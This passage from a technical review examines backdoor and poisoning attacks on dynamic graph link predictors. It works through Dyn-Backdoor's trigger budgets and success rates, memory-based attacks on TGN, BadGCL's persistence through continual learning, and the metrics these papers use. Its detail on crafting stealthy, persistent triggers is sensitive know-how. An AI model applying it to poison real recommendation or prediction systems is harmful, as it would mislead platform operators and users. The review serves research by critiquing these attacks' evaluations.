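The target model then evaluates each proposal. Chen, Xiong and colleagues call this arrangement a generative adversarial network (GAN) and the target model its "attack discriminator". In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. Here, the target model is used only to measure how close its predictions are to the ones the attacker wants. The loss doesn't reward triggers for resembling normal activity, unlike the adversarial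 loss that DPGBA uses in attacks on node labels. The attack's concealment depends mainly on the limit on the number of changed links.

To enforce that limit, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each link, ranks the links by the gradient's absolute size, and keeps the top

$$m = t \cdot N \cdot T,$$

where $t$ is a ratio that the attacker sets. Link-Backdoor's published update has no such ranking step. The absolute value shows how strongly a link affects the loss, but not whether adding it would help or hurt the attack. The selection therefore relies on the generator to have given the link the right state.

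The loss has two terms. Let $\tilde{S}_i$ be the $i$-th of $D$ sequences with the trigger, $p_i$ the model's score for the target link, and $y$ the attacker's chosen answer, which is 0 to hide the link and 1 to invent it. Then

$$L = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(p_i-y)^2 \;+\; 0.5\cdot\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big\lVert f(\tilde{S}_i)-\tilde{A}_i\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde{A}_i$ is the next snapshot in the poisoned data. The first term rewards a successful attack. The second rewards correct predictions for the rest of the network, and Chen, Xiong and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 to balance the two.

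The weight of the second term is unclear because the paper's formula does not specify whether the squared errors are summed or averaged over all pairs of nodes. The adjacency matrix of a 167-node network has nearly 28,000 entries, so a sum could easily outweigh the single target link. The second term also uses sequences that contain the trigger, whereas the attacker's stated aim is normal behaviour on sequences without it. The clean examples in the training data have to preserve that normal behaviour.

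The attacker repeatedly updates the generator to lower this loss, producing a set of candidate triggers. A sorting function, called the "filter discriminator", picks the candidate with the lowest loss. The attacker embeds this trigger in the training data and optimises it again at intervals during training.

### How many links one trigger changes

The preprint's experimental settings don't include the number of snapshots, $T$, so its formula gives the trigger's size only per snapshot, as $t \cdot N$. Chen, Xiong and colleagues set $t$ to 0.05 for hiding links and 0.03 for inventing them. On Radoslaw, a company's email network, a trigger that hides a link can change an average of $0.05 \times 167 = 8.35$ links per snapshot. If the model read ten snapshots, the trigger could change 83 links in total.

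The next table gives the limits for all four networks. A contact is one recorded email, message or meeting, and the average per node counts each contact once for each participant.

| Network | Nodes | Contacts | Days covered | Average contacts per node | Trigger links per snapshot, hiding / inventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw (company email) | 167 | 82,900 | 271 | 993 | 8 / 5 |
| Contact (meetings in person) | 274 | 28,200 | 4 | 206 | 14 / 8 |
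| Fb-forum (student forum) | 899 | 50,500 | 165 | 112 | 45 / 27 |
| DNC (leaked party emails) | 2,029 | 39,200 | 575 | 39 | 101 / 61 |

(The averages follow from the counts of nodes and contacts. The preprint prints much higher averages for Contact and Fb-forum, which do not match its own counts.)

The limit depends on the number of nodes, so it is least strict where there is the least activity. If the researchers had cut each dataset into 100 equal snapshots, a Radoslaw snapshot would have 829 emails on average, and the number of links changed by the trigger would equal about 1% of that figure. A DNC snapshot would have 392 emails on average, and the number of changed links would equal 26% of that figure. The trigger would change a higher percentage of the links themselves, because several emails between the same two people in one snapshot make only one link.

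The changes may also be concentrated on one person. Chen, Xiong and colleagues give the generator's output as $T \times N$ values, whereas a full sequence of adjacency matrices would have $T \times N \times N$. A natural reading is that the trigger covers the possible links of a single node, and that $t$ is the share of them the attacker may change. On DNC, one person could then gain or lose 101 links in every snapshot, which a defender would easily notice because the average person appears in only 39 emails over 575 days. On Radoslaw, eight changed links would be unremarkable for an employee with nearly a thousand emails.

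Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) propose a limit that suits changing graphs better. In their attacks on dynamic graph models, the number of changes the attacker makes at each step may be only a small fraction of the number the graph itself has undergone since the previous step. An attacker could then change many links in a busy week but few in a quiet one. Dyn-Backdoor's budget does not adjust in this way.

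Two further ratios, the poison ratio $p$ and the node ratio $n$, determine how much of the training data the attacker changes. Both are 0.05 in the main experiments. The preprint does not define $n$ precisely, but its discussion suggests that $n$ is the share of nodes, similar to the target's, that also receive the trigger in training. If so, the attacker would change several times as many links as one would expect from $m$.

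### Hiding a link and inventing one

Chen, Xiong and colleagues tested both hiding and inventing links on every network and model. To test hiding, they chose 50 target links that the clean model scored above 0.9. To test inventing, they chose 50 pairs with scores between 0 and 0.1. This makes the test harder than one that includes uncertain pairs, because a slight change in score would not cross a cut-off of 0.5.

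In most of the available data, the target link's state is the opposite of what the attacker wants. For example, an online shop might correctly predict that a customer will not buy a certain product. The attacker wants the trigger to make the shop recommend it anyway, because the product is profitable.

The attack generates each trigger for a specific target link. The attacker therefore controls one link at many times, whereas Link-Backdoor gives control over many pairs. Each new target apparently requires another round of optimisation and poisoning, so the attack loses the main efficiency advantage that backdoors have over evasion.

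The measure of success reflects this design. For each target link, the attack timestamp rate (ATR) is

$$\mathrm{ATR} = \frac{\text{timestamps at which the attack succeeds}}{\text{timestamps at which the clean model is correct}}.$$

Suppose the clean model predicts a link correctly at 20 test timestamps, and the trigger makes the backdoored model wrong at 15 of them. The ATR for this link is 75%. The paper's attack success rate (ASR) averages the ATR over the target links, weighting each link equally. An ASR of 90% could mean that the attack always works on 45 of the 50 links and never on the other five, or that it works on every link nine times out of ten. This ASR is therefore not directly comparable with the ASR of the static attacks, which count each pair once.

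### Results behind the 90% headline

Chen, Xiong and colleagues claim that their attack, Dyn-Backdoor, has a success rate above 90%, even under one possible defence. For hiding links, they report that it had the best results in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and model. They compared it with a random trigger, a trigger built from the gradients of a single epoch, and Dyn-One, a version of Dyn-Backdoor that generates the trigger only once. They also found that the backdoored model's AUC on clean data stayed close to the clean model's.

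The exception is DynRNN on DNC, where Dyn-Backdoor succeeded only 45.50% of the time and the simple gradient method reached 97.00%. Chen, Xiong and colleagues suggest that the generator has difficulty finding good triggers on DNC because the network is sparse and has more nodes than the others. The gradient method's success shows that effective triggers existed and the generator missed them. They also report that the generator converges much more slowly on large networks, which raises doubts about whether the attack scales.

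The next table shows the ASR on Radoslaw, in per cent. The "own" columns give the ASR for triggers optimised against the model under attack. The "transferred" columns give the average and range for triggers optimised against each of the other four models.

| Model under attack | Hiding, own | Hiding, transferred | Inventing, own | Inventing, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDNE | 100.0 | 94.3 (85.0 to 99.2) | 99.8 | 98.0 (97.0 to 99.1) |
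| DynAE | 100.0 | 74.7 (36.2 to 95.0) | 95.7 | 82.6 (74.0 to 88.4) |
| DynRNN | 97.2 | 80.7 (53.6 to 92.2) | 98.4 | 96.6 (95.0 to 97.7) |
| DynAERNN | 63.4 | 32.5 (26.8 to 41.9) | 72.6 | 59.6 (47.1 to 71.3) |
| E-LSTM-D | 75.0 | 26.9 (14.6 to 43.6) | 91.4 | 60.4 (52.3 to 67.3) |

Even when the attacker has full access to the model, attempts to hide links succeed 87.1% of the time on average, which is below the headline figure. They almost always succeed against three of the models but fail more than a third of the time against DynAERNN. Attempts to invent links succeed 91.6% of the time on average.

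When the attack succeeds, it usually changes the score greatly. DDNE gave the hidden links a mean score of 0.0002, although the clean model had scored each above 0.9. It gave the invented links a mean score of 0.99. This effect is much stronger than Link-Backdoor's, though the different models and larger triggers may explain some of the difference.

As in static graphs, the trigger's links may cause much of the effect even in a model without a backdoor. *Time-Aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to rewire a few links in different snapshots, which makes DDNE miss a target link without any poisoning. DDNE is also the easiest of the five models to attack with Dyn-Backdoor. The main experiments in the Dyn-Backdoor preprint do not apply the triggers to a cleanly trained model, so they do not separate evasion from the effect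 of the poisoned training.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues also varied $t$, $p$ and $n$ on Fb-forum, using the harder goal of hiding links. Success generally rose with the number of trigger links and the amount of poisoned data, which is some evidence that training on the trigger matters. But larger triggers made the attack on DynAERNN less successful. Chen, Xiong and colleagues suggest that too many changes destroy the data's original pattern and prevent the model from learning the trigger.

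### Why false links were easier

Inventing links worked better overall, even though the attacker used smaller triggers. On Radoslaw, the advantage came mostly from E-LSTM-D, where the success rate was 16 points higher, and DynAERNN, where it was 9 points higher. The success rate was slightly lower for DDNE and DynAE.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an unlinked pair has fewer neighbours to interfere with the trigger. A pair with a clean score above 0.9 probably has a long history of contact, which the trigger has to override. The other is that the models give more weight to existing links than to absent ones.

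E-LSTM-D's training loss shows how the second explanation could work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, like Kipf and Welling, give the scarce real links more weight in training. They do this by multiplying the error on each one by a factor $\beta$ greater than 1. This factor helps an attacker who adds a false link to the training data, because the model treats that link as real, but it does not help an attacker who deletes a link.

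A small calculation shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between a group of training examples, and the target link exists in a share $q$ of them. If errors on existing links count $\beta$ times as much in the gradient, the score that minimises the loss is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\beta q}{\beta q + 1 - q}.$$

With $\beta = 10$, the score exceeds 0.5 when the link exists in more than one in eleven examples (about 9%). To push the score below 0.5, the attacker would have to make the link absent from more than about 91% of them. With $\beta = 1$, both thresholds are 50%.

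This fits the large gap for E-LSTM-D, but Chen, Xiong and colleagues did not vary $\beta$ or compare targets with different numbers of neighbours, so they tested neither explanation directly. If the weighting is the main cause, a model owner could make false links harder to plant by lowering $\beta$, but the model would then miss more real links.

### Transfer to other models

An outside attacker would normally have to build the trigger using a surrogate model. Averaged over all pairs of different models on Radoslaw, transferred triggers hid links 61.8% of the time, 25 points below the rate for triggers built for the model under attack. They made the model predict nonexistent links 79.4% of the time, a drop of 12 points. Link-Backdoor's success rate fell far less in transfer, but this test is more demanding because the five snapshot models differ more from each other than Link-Backdoor's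 surrogates and victims did.

Most of the loss occurs on two victim models, DynAERNN and E-LSTM-D. When the goal was to hide links, transferred triggers succeeded between 27% and 42% of the time on DynAERNN and between 15% and 44% on E-LSTM-D. The preprint's text overstates two of these results. It gives 63% for triggers transferred from DDNE to DynAERNN and 58.89% for those from DynRNN to E-LSTM-D, while the results table gives 26.91% and 23.98%.

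Next to most success rates in the table, Chen, Xiong and colleagues print the percentage change from the trigger's success rate on its own surrogate, which can make a weak transfer look like an improvement. Triggers from DynAERNN hid links from DDNE 84.97% of the time, and the table marks this as a 34% increase because the same triggers reached only 63.40% on DynAERNN. But triggers built for DDNE itself reached 100%, so using the surrogate lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points.

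This example also suggests that the choice of victim model matters more than the quality of the trigger. DDNE was vulnerable to triggers from every surrogate, including those that worked poorly on the surrogate that produced them. Chen, Xiong and colleagues attribute the resistance of DynAERNN and E-LSTM-D to their additional layers, which they say spread out the information that guides the trigger. Another possibility is that both models compress each snapshot before passing it to an LSTM, and the compression removes small changes. Neither explains why E-LSTM-D resisted transferred triggers so much more than its own.

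The transfer test covers only the smallest of the four networks. Chen, Xiong and colleagues list black-box attacks as future work because Dyn-Backdoor needs feedback from the target model. An attacker who doesn't know the target model's architecture would probably be better at making it predict false links than at making it miss real ones, but could not count on the headline success rate for either.

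### When in the sequence the trigger appears

Unlike a static trigger, a trigger in a sequence of snapshots has a position in time as well as in the graph. Chen, Xiong and colleagues tested different injection times with $t$, $p$ and $n$ all set to 0.03. The preprint's main text does not report the results, so it does not establish whether early or late snapshots matter more.

Recent snapshots may matter more because the LSTM's memory of earlier ones can fade. If the forget gate stays at 0.8 and the model reads ten snapshots, nine more updates follow the first, leaving only $0.8^9$, or about 13%, of its original contribution to the memory. However, a trained LSTM can keep its forget gate closer to 1 for information that is useful later, and training on the trigger might have this effect. If placing the trigger only in late snapshots were enough, the attacker could use a shorter and less conspicuous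 one.

An attacker who acts inside the network must start placing the trigger $T$ intervals before the prediction they want to control, because the model reads $T$ past snapshots. If each snapshot covers a week and $T$ is ten, preparation takes ten weeks. The attacker can act at any time within each week, because these models, unlike those that read event streams, ignore the order of contacts inside a snapshot.

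Controlling several predictions in a row is harder. Suppose $T=3$ and the trigger consists of subgraphs $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$. To control the prediction for week 4, the attacker must place them in weeks 1, 2 and 3. To control the prediction for week 5, the same subgraphs must appear in weeks 2, 3 and 4. Week 2 would have to contain $g_2$ for the first prediction and $g_1$ for the second, but an attacker inside the network can create only one version of week 2. Repeating the trigger end to end would line it up with the model's window only once every three weeks.

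An attacker who can edit the model's input directly can avoid this problem by inserting a fresh copy of the trigger before every prediction. The attack timestamp rate fits this stronger attacker, since Chen, Xiong and colleagues assume the trigger is available for every test sequence. An outsider who can only send emails or messages might still control a single important prediction, but the published rates do not measure how often they could repeat this in consecutive snapshots.

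## Event streams and models that keep learning

Unlike snapshot models, a continuous-time model processes interactions in order, each with its own timestamp, so the order and spacing of a trigger's events can matter. Many of these models also update their stored information about a node each time it interacts, so a trigger's effect can fade soon after the attacker inserts it. Most published attacks on these models try to reduce overall performance rather than plant a backdoor, but they show some of what a trigger would have to withstand.

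### How a model processes a stream

The best-known target is TGN (Temporal Graph Network), which keeps a vector called a memory for each node. When $u$ and $v$ interact at time $t$, TGN builds a message for $u$ and uses it to update $u$'s memory. Lee, Lee and Shin (2023), in *Spear and Shield*, write the two steps as

$$m_u(t) = \big[\,s_u(t^-)\,\|\,s_v(t^-)\,\|\,\Phi(t-t_u^-)\,\|\,e_{uv}\,\big], \qquad s_u(t)=\mathrm{GRU}\big(s_u(t^-),\,m_u(t)\big).$$

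Here $s_u(t^-)$ and $s_v(t^-)$ are the two memories just before the interaction, $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the interaction, and $\|$ concatenates the vectors. The time encoder $\Phi(\Delta t)=\cos(\omega\Delta t+\phi)$, with learned $\omega$ and $\phi$, encodes the time since $u$'s last interaction. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM, then uses the message to update $u$'s memory. TGN updates $v$'s memory in the same way.

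To score a possible interaction between two nodes, TGN computes an embedding for each by combining information from the nodes it has interacted with, using learned attention weights. A classifier then scores the pair of embeddings. Training rewards high scores for real interactions and low scores for pairings with randomly chosen nodes.

JODIE, an earlier model, uses two recurrent networks to update the embeddings of the two nodes in each interaction, such as a user and an item, as it arrives. TGAT has no memory and computes a node's embedding afresh from the node's past interactions. Implementations usually use only a sample of these, often the most recent ones.

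All three can work without node features, and some common benchmark streams provide none. An injected node starts with an empty memory. Without node features, the attacker can use it to influence other nodes only by choosing which nodes it contacts, when, and with what interaction features.

### What a trigger would need

Suppose a new account $w$ contacts $u$ and then $v$. At the first contact, $w$'s memory is empty, so $u$'s memory records little more than the contact itself. But $w$'s memory now contains information about $u$, which the second contact passes to $v$. $u$'s memory still contains nothing about $v$. In a model like JODIE, the attacker would need a third event, from $w$ back to $u$, to add that information. TGN can do without the third event because attention lets $u$'s embedding draw on $w$'s current memory.

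The gaps between events could also identify the trigger. The attacker doesn't control the first gap, which depends on when $u$ last interacted with someone else. But if $w$ contacts $u$ three times in quick succession and $u$ does nothing in between, the attacker sets the other two gaps. A 40-second gap followed by a 90-second gap could mark a trigger without any node features.

The trigger must also arrive early enough to affect the memory used for the target prediction. TGN usually processes events in batches and uses the same memory state for every prediction in a batch, so a trigger in the same batch as the target prediction comes too late. Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, trained with batches of 600 events. In their Wikipedia data, which has 157,000 interactions over 31 days, 600 events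 span just under three hours on average.

A trigger that arrives too early may not last. If the GRU replaces a tenth of a node's memory at each interaction, $0.9^k$ of the trigger remains after $k$ interactions, or about 10% after 22. Unlike in the snapshot models, this decay depends on how active the target is. The average node has 35 interactions a month in the Wikipedia data and 118 in the MOOC data, which comes from an online course platform. Twenty-two interactions therefore take about 20 days on Wikipedia and less than six on MOOC. A model that uses only the ten most recent interactions would lose the trigger after ten more, or about nine days on Wikipedia. Training on the trigger could make the GRU preserve it for longer, but the attacker can't stop the target from interacting.

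The attacker also has to act without knowing what will happen next. *LORETTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) points out that old changes quickly lose influence as new interactions arrive, while the attacker cannot yet see future ones. *MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that a realistic attacker knows at most the existing nodes and interactions. It notes that the best moments to intervene may have passed by the time such an attacker has watched the graph evolve and identified them.

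Someone who supplies a recorded dataset for training can see the whole history and poison it by inserting trigger events shortly before interactions that really took place. That would be a clean-label attack, with no false interactions between existing users. An outsider on a live platform can't do this reliably, because they don't know which two users are about to interact.

Such an outsider could instead stage complete training examples with fake accounts. Fake account $w$ contacts two others, $a$ and $b$, which then contact each other. The attacker controls every node and interaction, so no real user has to accept anything, and the attack meets the strict definition of node injection. For the attack to work, the model would still have to apply what it learned from the fake accounts to real ones, and none of the attacks below tests whether it does.

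In a static graph, a false link can act as both a label and a path for messages. Event streams remove this difficulty because a temporal model scores a pair before it processes their interaction. The label therefore cannot affect its own prediction, although it can affect later ones.

### Attacks that damage the whole model

Three recent poisoning attacks try to worsen a temporal model's link predictions in general. The papers report the damage using mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each real interaction, the model ranks the true partner among 100 random alternatives, and the score is one divided by that rank, so fourth place scores 0.25. MRR is the average of these scores, and the papers multiply it by 100.

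| Attack | What the attacker changes before training | Data affected | Budget, as a share of interactions | New nodes | Average fall in MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Spear | Adds interactions | Training, validation and test | 30% | None | 18.9% |
| HIA | Adds and deletes interactions | Training | 30% | None | 35.55% |
| LoReTTA | Deletes interactions and adds replacements | Training | 30% | None | 29.47% |

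The averages cover different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The budgets are also very large for link backdoors. On Wikipedia, a 30% budget is about 47,000 interactions, while Sun and colleagues' single-node trigger needed five poisoned pairs on Cora.

T-Spear, from Lee and colleagues, trains a TGN as a surrogate and adds interactions that the surrogate scores as unlikely. To make them less conspicuous, the attacker draws their timestamps from the distribution of the real ones and uses only recently active nodes. An assignment algorithm chooses low-scoring pairs that share as few nodes as possible, so that no node suddenly becomes a hub. The rule on active nodes restricts node injection because it would bar a new node's first interaction, even though real platforms gain new users all the time.

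Much of the damage comes from the number of false interactions rather than how they are chosen. Against TGN on Wikipedia, T-Spear reduced MRR from 80.5 to 60.0, while adding random interactions reduced it to 66.0. Across all models and datasets, the average fall was 18.9% for T-Spear and 14.7% for random additions. The effect was small on some networks. For TGN on UCI, a network of messages between students, MRR fell only from 44.2 to 41.6.

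Lee and colleagues also inserted false interactions into the test period, although they measured predictions only for the real ones. Their result therefore combines the harm from poisoned training, which gives the model worse weights, with the harm from false interactions in the test period, which corrupt the memories it uses for predictions. For a backdoor, separating these effects would show whether the model had learned a rule or was merely reacting to recent events.

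HIA (High Impact Attack), from Jeon and colleagues, also trains a surrogate TGN but targets influential nodes. It scores each node by a weighted sum of how fast its number of links is growing (weight 0.5), how often it lies on shortest paths between other nodes (0.3), and how many links it has within its community (0.2). Near the highest-scoring nodes, it then deletes interactions to which the surrogate assigns a high probability and adds ones to which it assigns a low probability. The attacker needs the training data but not the victim model.

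The paper's abstract gives 35.55% as the largest fall in MRR, but its results table shows that this is the average over 20 combinations of dataset and model. The individual falls range from 16% for TGAT on Reddit to 65% for JODIE on Wikipedia. T-Spear's average in the same table is 23.70%. But many of the comparison figures for Wikipedia and MOOC match Lee and colleagues' to the last decimal, including the variation between runs. Jeon and colleagues probably took them from that earlier paper, where the attacker had also altered the test period. If so, the comparison favoured T-Spear, and HIA's advantage may be larger than the table shows.

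An outsider with fake accounts could not delete other people's interactions, so HIA's results without deletion are more relevant to node injection. For TGN on Wikipedia, the full attack reduced the MRR to 46.31, deletion alone to 50.88 and addition alone to 52.45. Adding interactions was therefore enough to cause most of the damage, but HIA adds them between existing nodes.

LoReTTA works without a surrogate model. Pal and colleagues tested 16 ways of choosing which interactions to delete, including some that favour important links and others that favour moments when the nodes' relative importance changes sharply. The attacker replaces each deleted interaction with one between two recently active nodes that have never interacted, while keeping each node's number of links roughly constant. This last rule, like T-Spear's rule on recent activity, prevents the attacker from using a new account.

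Pal and colleagues define the budget as the total number of deletions and additions, but they describe deleting a full budget's worth of interactions and then replacing each one. Read literally, this procedure makes twice as many changes as the budget allows. The maximum falls they report are 15.6% on Enron (an email network), 28.8% on UCI, 31.5% on Wikipedia and 42.0% on MOOC. These four figures average 29.475%, almost exactly the average fall the paper reports, so either the paper averaged the best result on each dataset or the four "maxima" are themselves averages. TGAT and DySAT, a model that reads snapshots, ran out of memory on MOOC, so the results do not cover every combination of model and dataset.

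All three attacks degrade performance on clean data, which a backdoor attacker tries to avoid, and none has a trigger that the attacker can activate later. They show that memory-based models are sensitive to false history, but they don't show that an attacker can implant a backdoor in such a model.

### Making a change last

In MemFreezing, which comes closer to the problem of timing, the attacker adds fake nodes or interactions that push the memories of existing nodes into a stable state, after which they respond little to new events. These nodes pass the frozen state on to their neighbours. The attacker doesn't need to know what happens after the attack. The conference slides show that the nodes' memories normally change a great deal over time but tend to stay stable under the attack. Even with defences, accuracy remained about 10% lower over time.

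This is the best evidence here that new nodes can have a lasting effect on a temporal model, although the effect is again general damage. Freezing a target's memory could hinder a backdoor, because the target would not register a trigger that arrives later. But it could help an attacker who wrote the trigger into memory before freezing it, because the target's later activity would not overwrite the trigger. Dai, Liu and colleagues do not present such an attack.

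### A backdoor that survives later training

If the operator keeps training the model on new data, a trigger also has to keep working as the weights change. Neural networks tend to forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones. Continual-learning methods counter this by replaying old examples, penalising changes that would disturb old knowledge, or giving each task its own parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask in *BadGCL* whether these methods also preserve a backdoor. Their models classify nodes rather than predict links, but the trigger consists of new nodes.

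The model learns a sequence of tasks, each with two node classes. There are 35 tasks on CoraFull (a larger version of Cora) and 20 each on Reddit and OGB-arxiv. The attacker has full control of the first task only, including the loss function and the weight updates. The victim then trains the model on clean data. This setup fits a dishonest supplier of a pre-trained model better than an outsider with fake accounts.

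The attacker first trains a clean model. With its weights fixed, the attacker then optimises a small subgraph of new nodes, both features and links, so that attaching it to a node produces the target label. An extra loss makes the backdoor's gradient resemble the gradient of clean training:

$$L_{\mathrm{MI}} = -\log\frac{\exp(q_0/\tau)}{\sum_{r=0}^{R}\exp(q_r/\tau)}.$$

Here $q_0$ is the cosine similarity between the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient for the whole first task, and $q_1$ to $q_R$ are its similarities to gradients from random clean subsets. The parameter $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Two more terms keep the trigger's effect similar across message-passing layers and limit the number of links inside the trigger. Finally, the attacker briefly trains the model on clean nodes and on nodes with the trigger and a false label.

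Li, Zhao and colleagues explain persistence by splitting the backdoor's loss into two parts:

$$L_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{cl}}(\theta) + \Phi(\theta).$$

The first part is the clean loss on the first task, which continual learning is designed to keep low. The second is the gap between the two losses. If aligned gradients keep this gap small, preserving performance on the clean task also preserves the backdoor.

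There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. The attacker computes the clean gradient after clean training, when it should be close to zero, so its direction may be mostly noise. The random subsets also come from the same clean task, and it is unclear why the backdoor gradient should resemble the full clean gradient but differ from the gradients on those subsets. The attack did persist poorly without this loss, so the loss helps, but perhaps for another reason.

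The next table gives results after the last task for PDGNNs, a method that stores and replays compressed neighbourhoods. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then the ASR on nodes from the first task, both in per cent. The model must choose among all the classes it has seen. P-Trojan is a backdoor for language models that Li, Zhao and colleagues adapted to graphs.

| Attack | CoraFull | Reddit | OGB-arxiv |
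|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 78.1 / not given | 95.1 / not given | 52.2 / not given |
| GTA | 16.4 / 3.1 | 27.0 / 5.4 | 4.1 / 5.2 |
| UGBA | 15.9 / 3.1 | 27.9 / 5.4 | 3.2 / 4.9 |
| P-Trojan | 58.7 / 67.9 | 62.6 / 59.4 | 29.4 / 58.2 |
| BadGCL | 77.9 / 98.7 | 95.1 / 95.5 | 52.1 / 95.7 |

BadGCL barely reduces clean accuracy and succeeds on more than 95% of targets. Under the older attacks GTA and UGBA, the models forgot most of their clean knowledge, although the attacker had poisoned only one task out of 20 or 35. A model that forgets nearly everything will also forget its backdoor, so the comparison does not show how well GTA or UGBA would persist in a model that retained its clean knowledge.

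In an easier test, the model knows which task a node belongs to and chooses between only two classes. The older graph attacks end with an ASR of 50% to 55% on CoraFull in this test, about what guessing would give. On a method with separate parameters for each task, BadGCL's ASR stays at 100%, because later training does not change the parameters that contain the backdoor.

BadGCL's persistence does not depend on one particular starting task. When the researchers shuffled all the tasks on Reddit and poisoned whichever came first, the attack success rate averaged 93.0% in the harder test. On CoraFull, removing the term that keeps the trigger's effect similar across layers reduced the success rate from 98.7% to 92.5%.

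The missing figures in the table's first row matter more. The attacker optimises the trigger against a clean model, so it may change predictions even before any poisoning. Li, Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the trigger works on a model trained on the same tasks without poisoning. Some of the persistence could therefore be evasion, where the trigger subgraph resembles the target class and works as long as the model retains what it learned about that class. The ASR rose when a later task on OGB-arxiv repeated the first one, which is consistent with a preserved backdoor but also with the model relearning the class.

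A similar ambiguity would arise in link prediction. A link predictor keeps learning from clean data that nodes with a shared neighbour are likely to connect, so a trigger based on a shared neighbour could still work after retraining without any special design. Its continued success would then be weak evidence that the backdoor had survived.

### What a node-injecting backdoor would have to show

None of the attacks above is a backdoor that adds nodes to a dynamic graph to control a predicted link. Dyn-Backdoor controls predicted links but changes links among existing nodes, MemFreezing can add nodes but causes general damage, and BadGCL attaches trigger nodes but changes node labels. The parts of such an attack exist separately, but the work above provides no direct evidence of how well they would work together.

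To demonstrate a backdoor convincingly, researchers would fix the trigger before the test period begins, including which new accounts contact whom, in what order and at what intervals. The attacker would then apply it without seeing later events. To distinguish a backdoor from evasion, the researchers would need to apply the same trigger to a clean model and a poisoned one, and compare how much the target's score rises in each. They should also repeat the test with the same contacts in a different order or at different intervals. If the poisoned model responds just as strongly, it has learned to react to a busy new account or a shared neighbour rather than to the trigger.

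Experiments need a separate control for node memory, because it could carry traces of poisoned events from training into the test period. Researchers could keep the poisoned model's weights but rebuild every node's memory from the clean history, then insert a new trigger. If the trigger still works, the backdoor is in the weights. Otherwise, the attack depended on leftover memories, and an operator could remove it by rebuilding them.

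Evaluations would also have to measure how quickly the trigger fades, because a single average success rate could hide the fact that an attack works only in the first hour, or only on inactive users. Counting the target's own interactions between the trigger and the prediction would be more informative than measuring the delay in days, since each interaction can overwrite the trigger. Repeating the test after several rounds of clean retraining would show whether the rule in the weights fades as well.

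## How success and stealth are measured

Researchers usually support published backdoor attacks on static graphs and snapshots with a high attack success rate (ASR) and a small benign performance drop (BPD). An unpoisoned link predictor can produce the same two results, so these attacks need a comparison with a clean model to be convincing, as would a temporal backdoor. An attack whose trigger is easy to see can also produce both results.

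### Successes that barely pass the cut-off

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets whose score passes a cut-off. In a graph autoencoder, any positive inner product passes a cut-off of 0.5. Zheng and colleagues do not state their cut-off, but the lowest average misclassification confidence (AMC) in their main results is 0.525, which is consistent with a cut-off of 0.5.

The AMC is hard to interpret alone because it averages only the successes. A better trigger can lower it by pushing more borderline pairs just over the cut-off. On Pubmed with VGAE, Link-Backdoor had the highest ASR of the five methods tested (85.2%) and the lowest AMC (0.545). Two attacks with similar success rates can also have very different AMCs. Against GIC on Cora, the particle swarm variant succeeded on 96.7% of targets with an AMC of 0.65, and Link-Backdoor succeeded on 99.4% with an AMC of 0.98. Scores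 of 0.65 and 0.98 require inner products of 0.6 and 3.9, respectively.

Together, the ASR and AMC limit how many targets could pass a stricter cut-off. Suppose every successful score is at least 0.5 and their mean is $\mu$. If a share $s$ of them reaches some higher value $c$, the mean must be at least $0.5(1-s)+cs$, so

$$s \le \frac{\mu-0.5}{c-0.5}.$$

For GAE on Cora, $\mu$ is 0.6125, so at most 37.5% of the successes can reach a score of 0.8. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore reduce the ASR from 81.3% to at most 30.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other Link-Backdoor results.

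| Model and network | Reported ASR (%) | AMC | Highest possible ASR with a cut-off of 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGAE, Pubmed | 85.2 | 0.55 | 12.8 |
| ARVGA, CS | 68.7 | 0.56 | 14.3 |
| GAE, Cora | 81.3 | 0.61 | 30.5 |
| ARGA, Citeseer | 98.8 | 0.71 | 70.2 |
| GIC, Cora | 99.4 | 0.98 | 99.4 |

The AMC was below 0.65 in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and network, so at most half of the successes in those cases could have reached 0.8. The attack on GIC is much stronger. By a similar calculation, at least 90% of its targets on Cora must have scored above 0.8.

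A score of 0.6 would still be a strong result if the model gave most real links about the same score, but Zheng and colleagues do not report the scores of real links. Sun and colleagues do not report the AMC, so their success rates of 99% could come from scores near 0.5 or near 1.

Researchers could avoid an arbitrary cut-off by choosing one that accepts a fixed share of unlinked pairs. That share has to be small, because on Cora, accepting even 1% of unlinked pairs produces about 36,600 false links, nearly seven times the number of real ones.

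### Running the trigger on a clean model

To find out what the poisoning contributed, researchers need four measurements on the same unlinked pairs. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the shares that a clean model predicts as linked without and with the trigger, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the same shares for the backdoored model. The part of the trigger's effect that comes from poisoning is

$$\Delta = (b_1-b_0)-(c_1-c_0).$$

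The next table uses invented numbers for three imaginary attacks, all with an ASR of 92%.

| Share of pairs predicted as linked (invented, %) | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger ($c_0$) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clean model, trigger ($c_1$) | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Backdoored model, no trigger ($b_0$) | 6 | 6 | 90 |
| Backdoored model, trigger ($b_1$) | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Added by poisoning ($\Delta$) | 11 | 83 | −1 |

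Attack A is mostly evasion, since its trigger already works on a clean model. Attack B is a real backdoor. Attack C makes the model predict a link for almost every pair, with or without the trigger.

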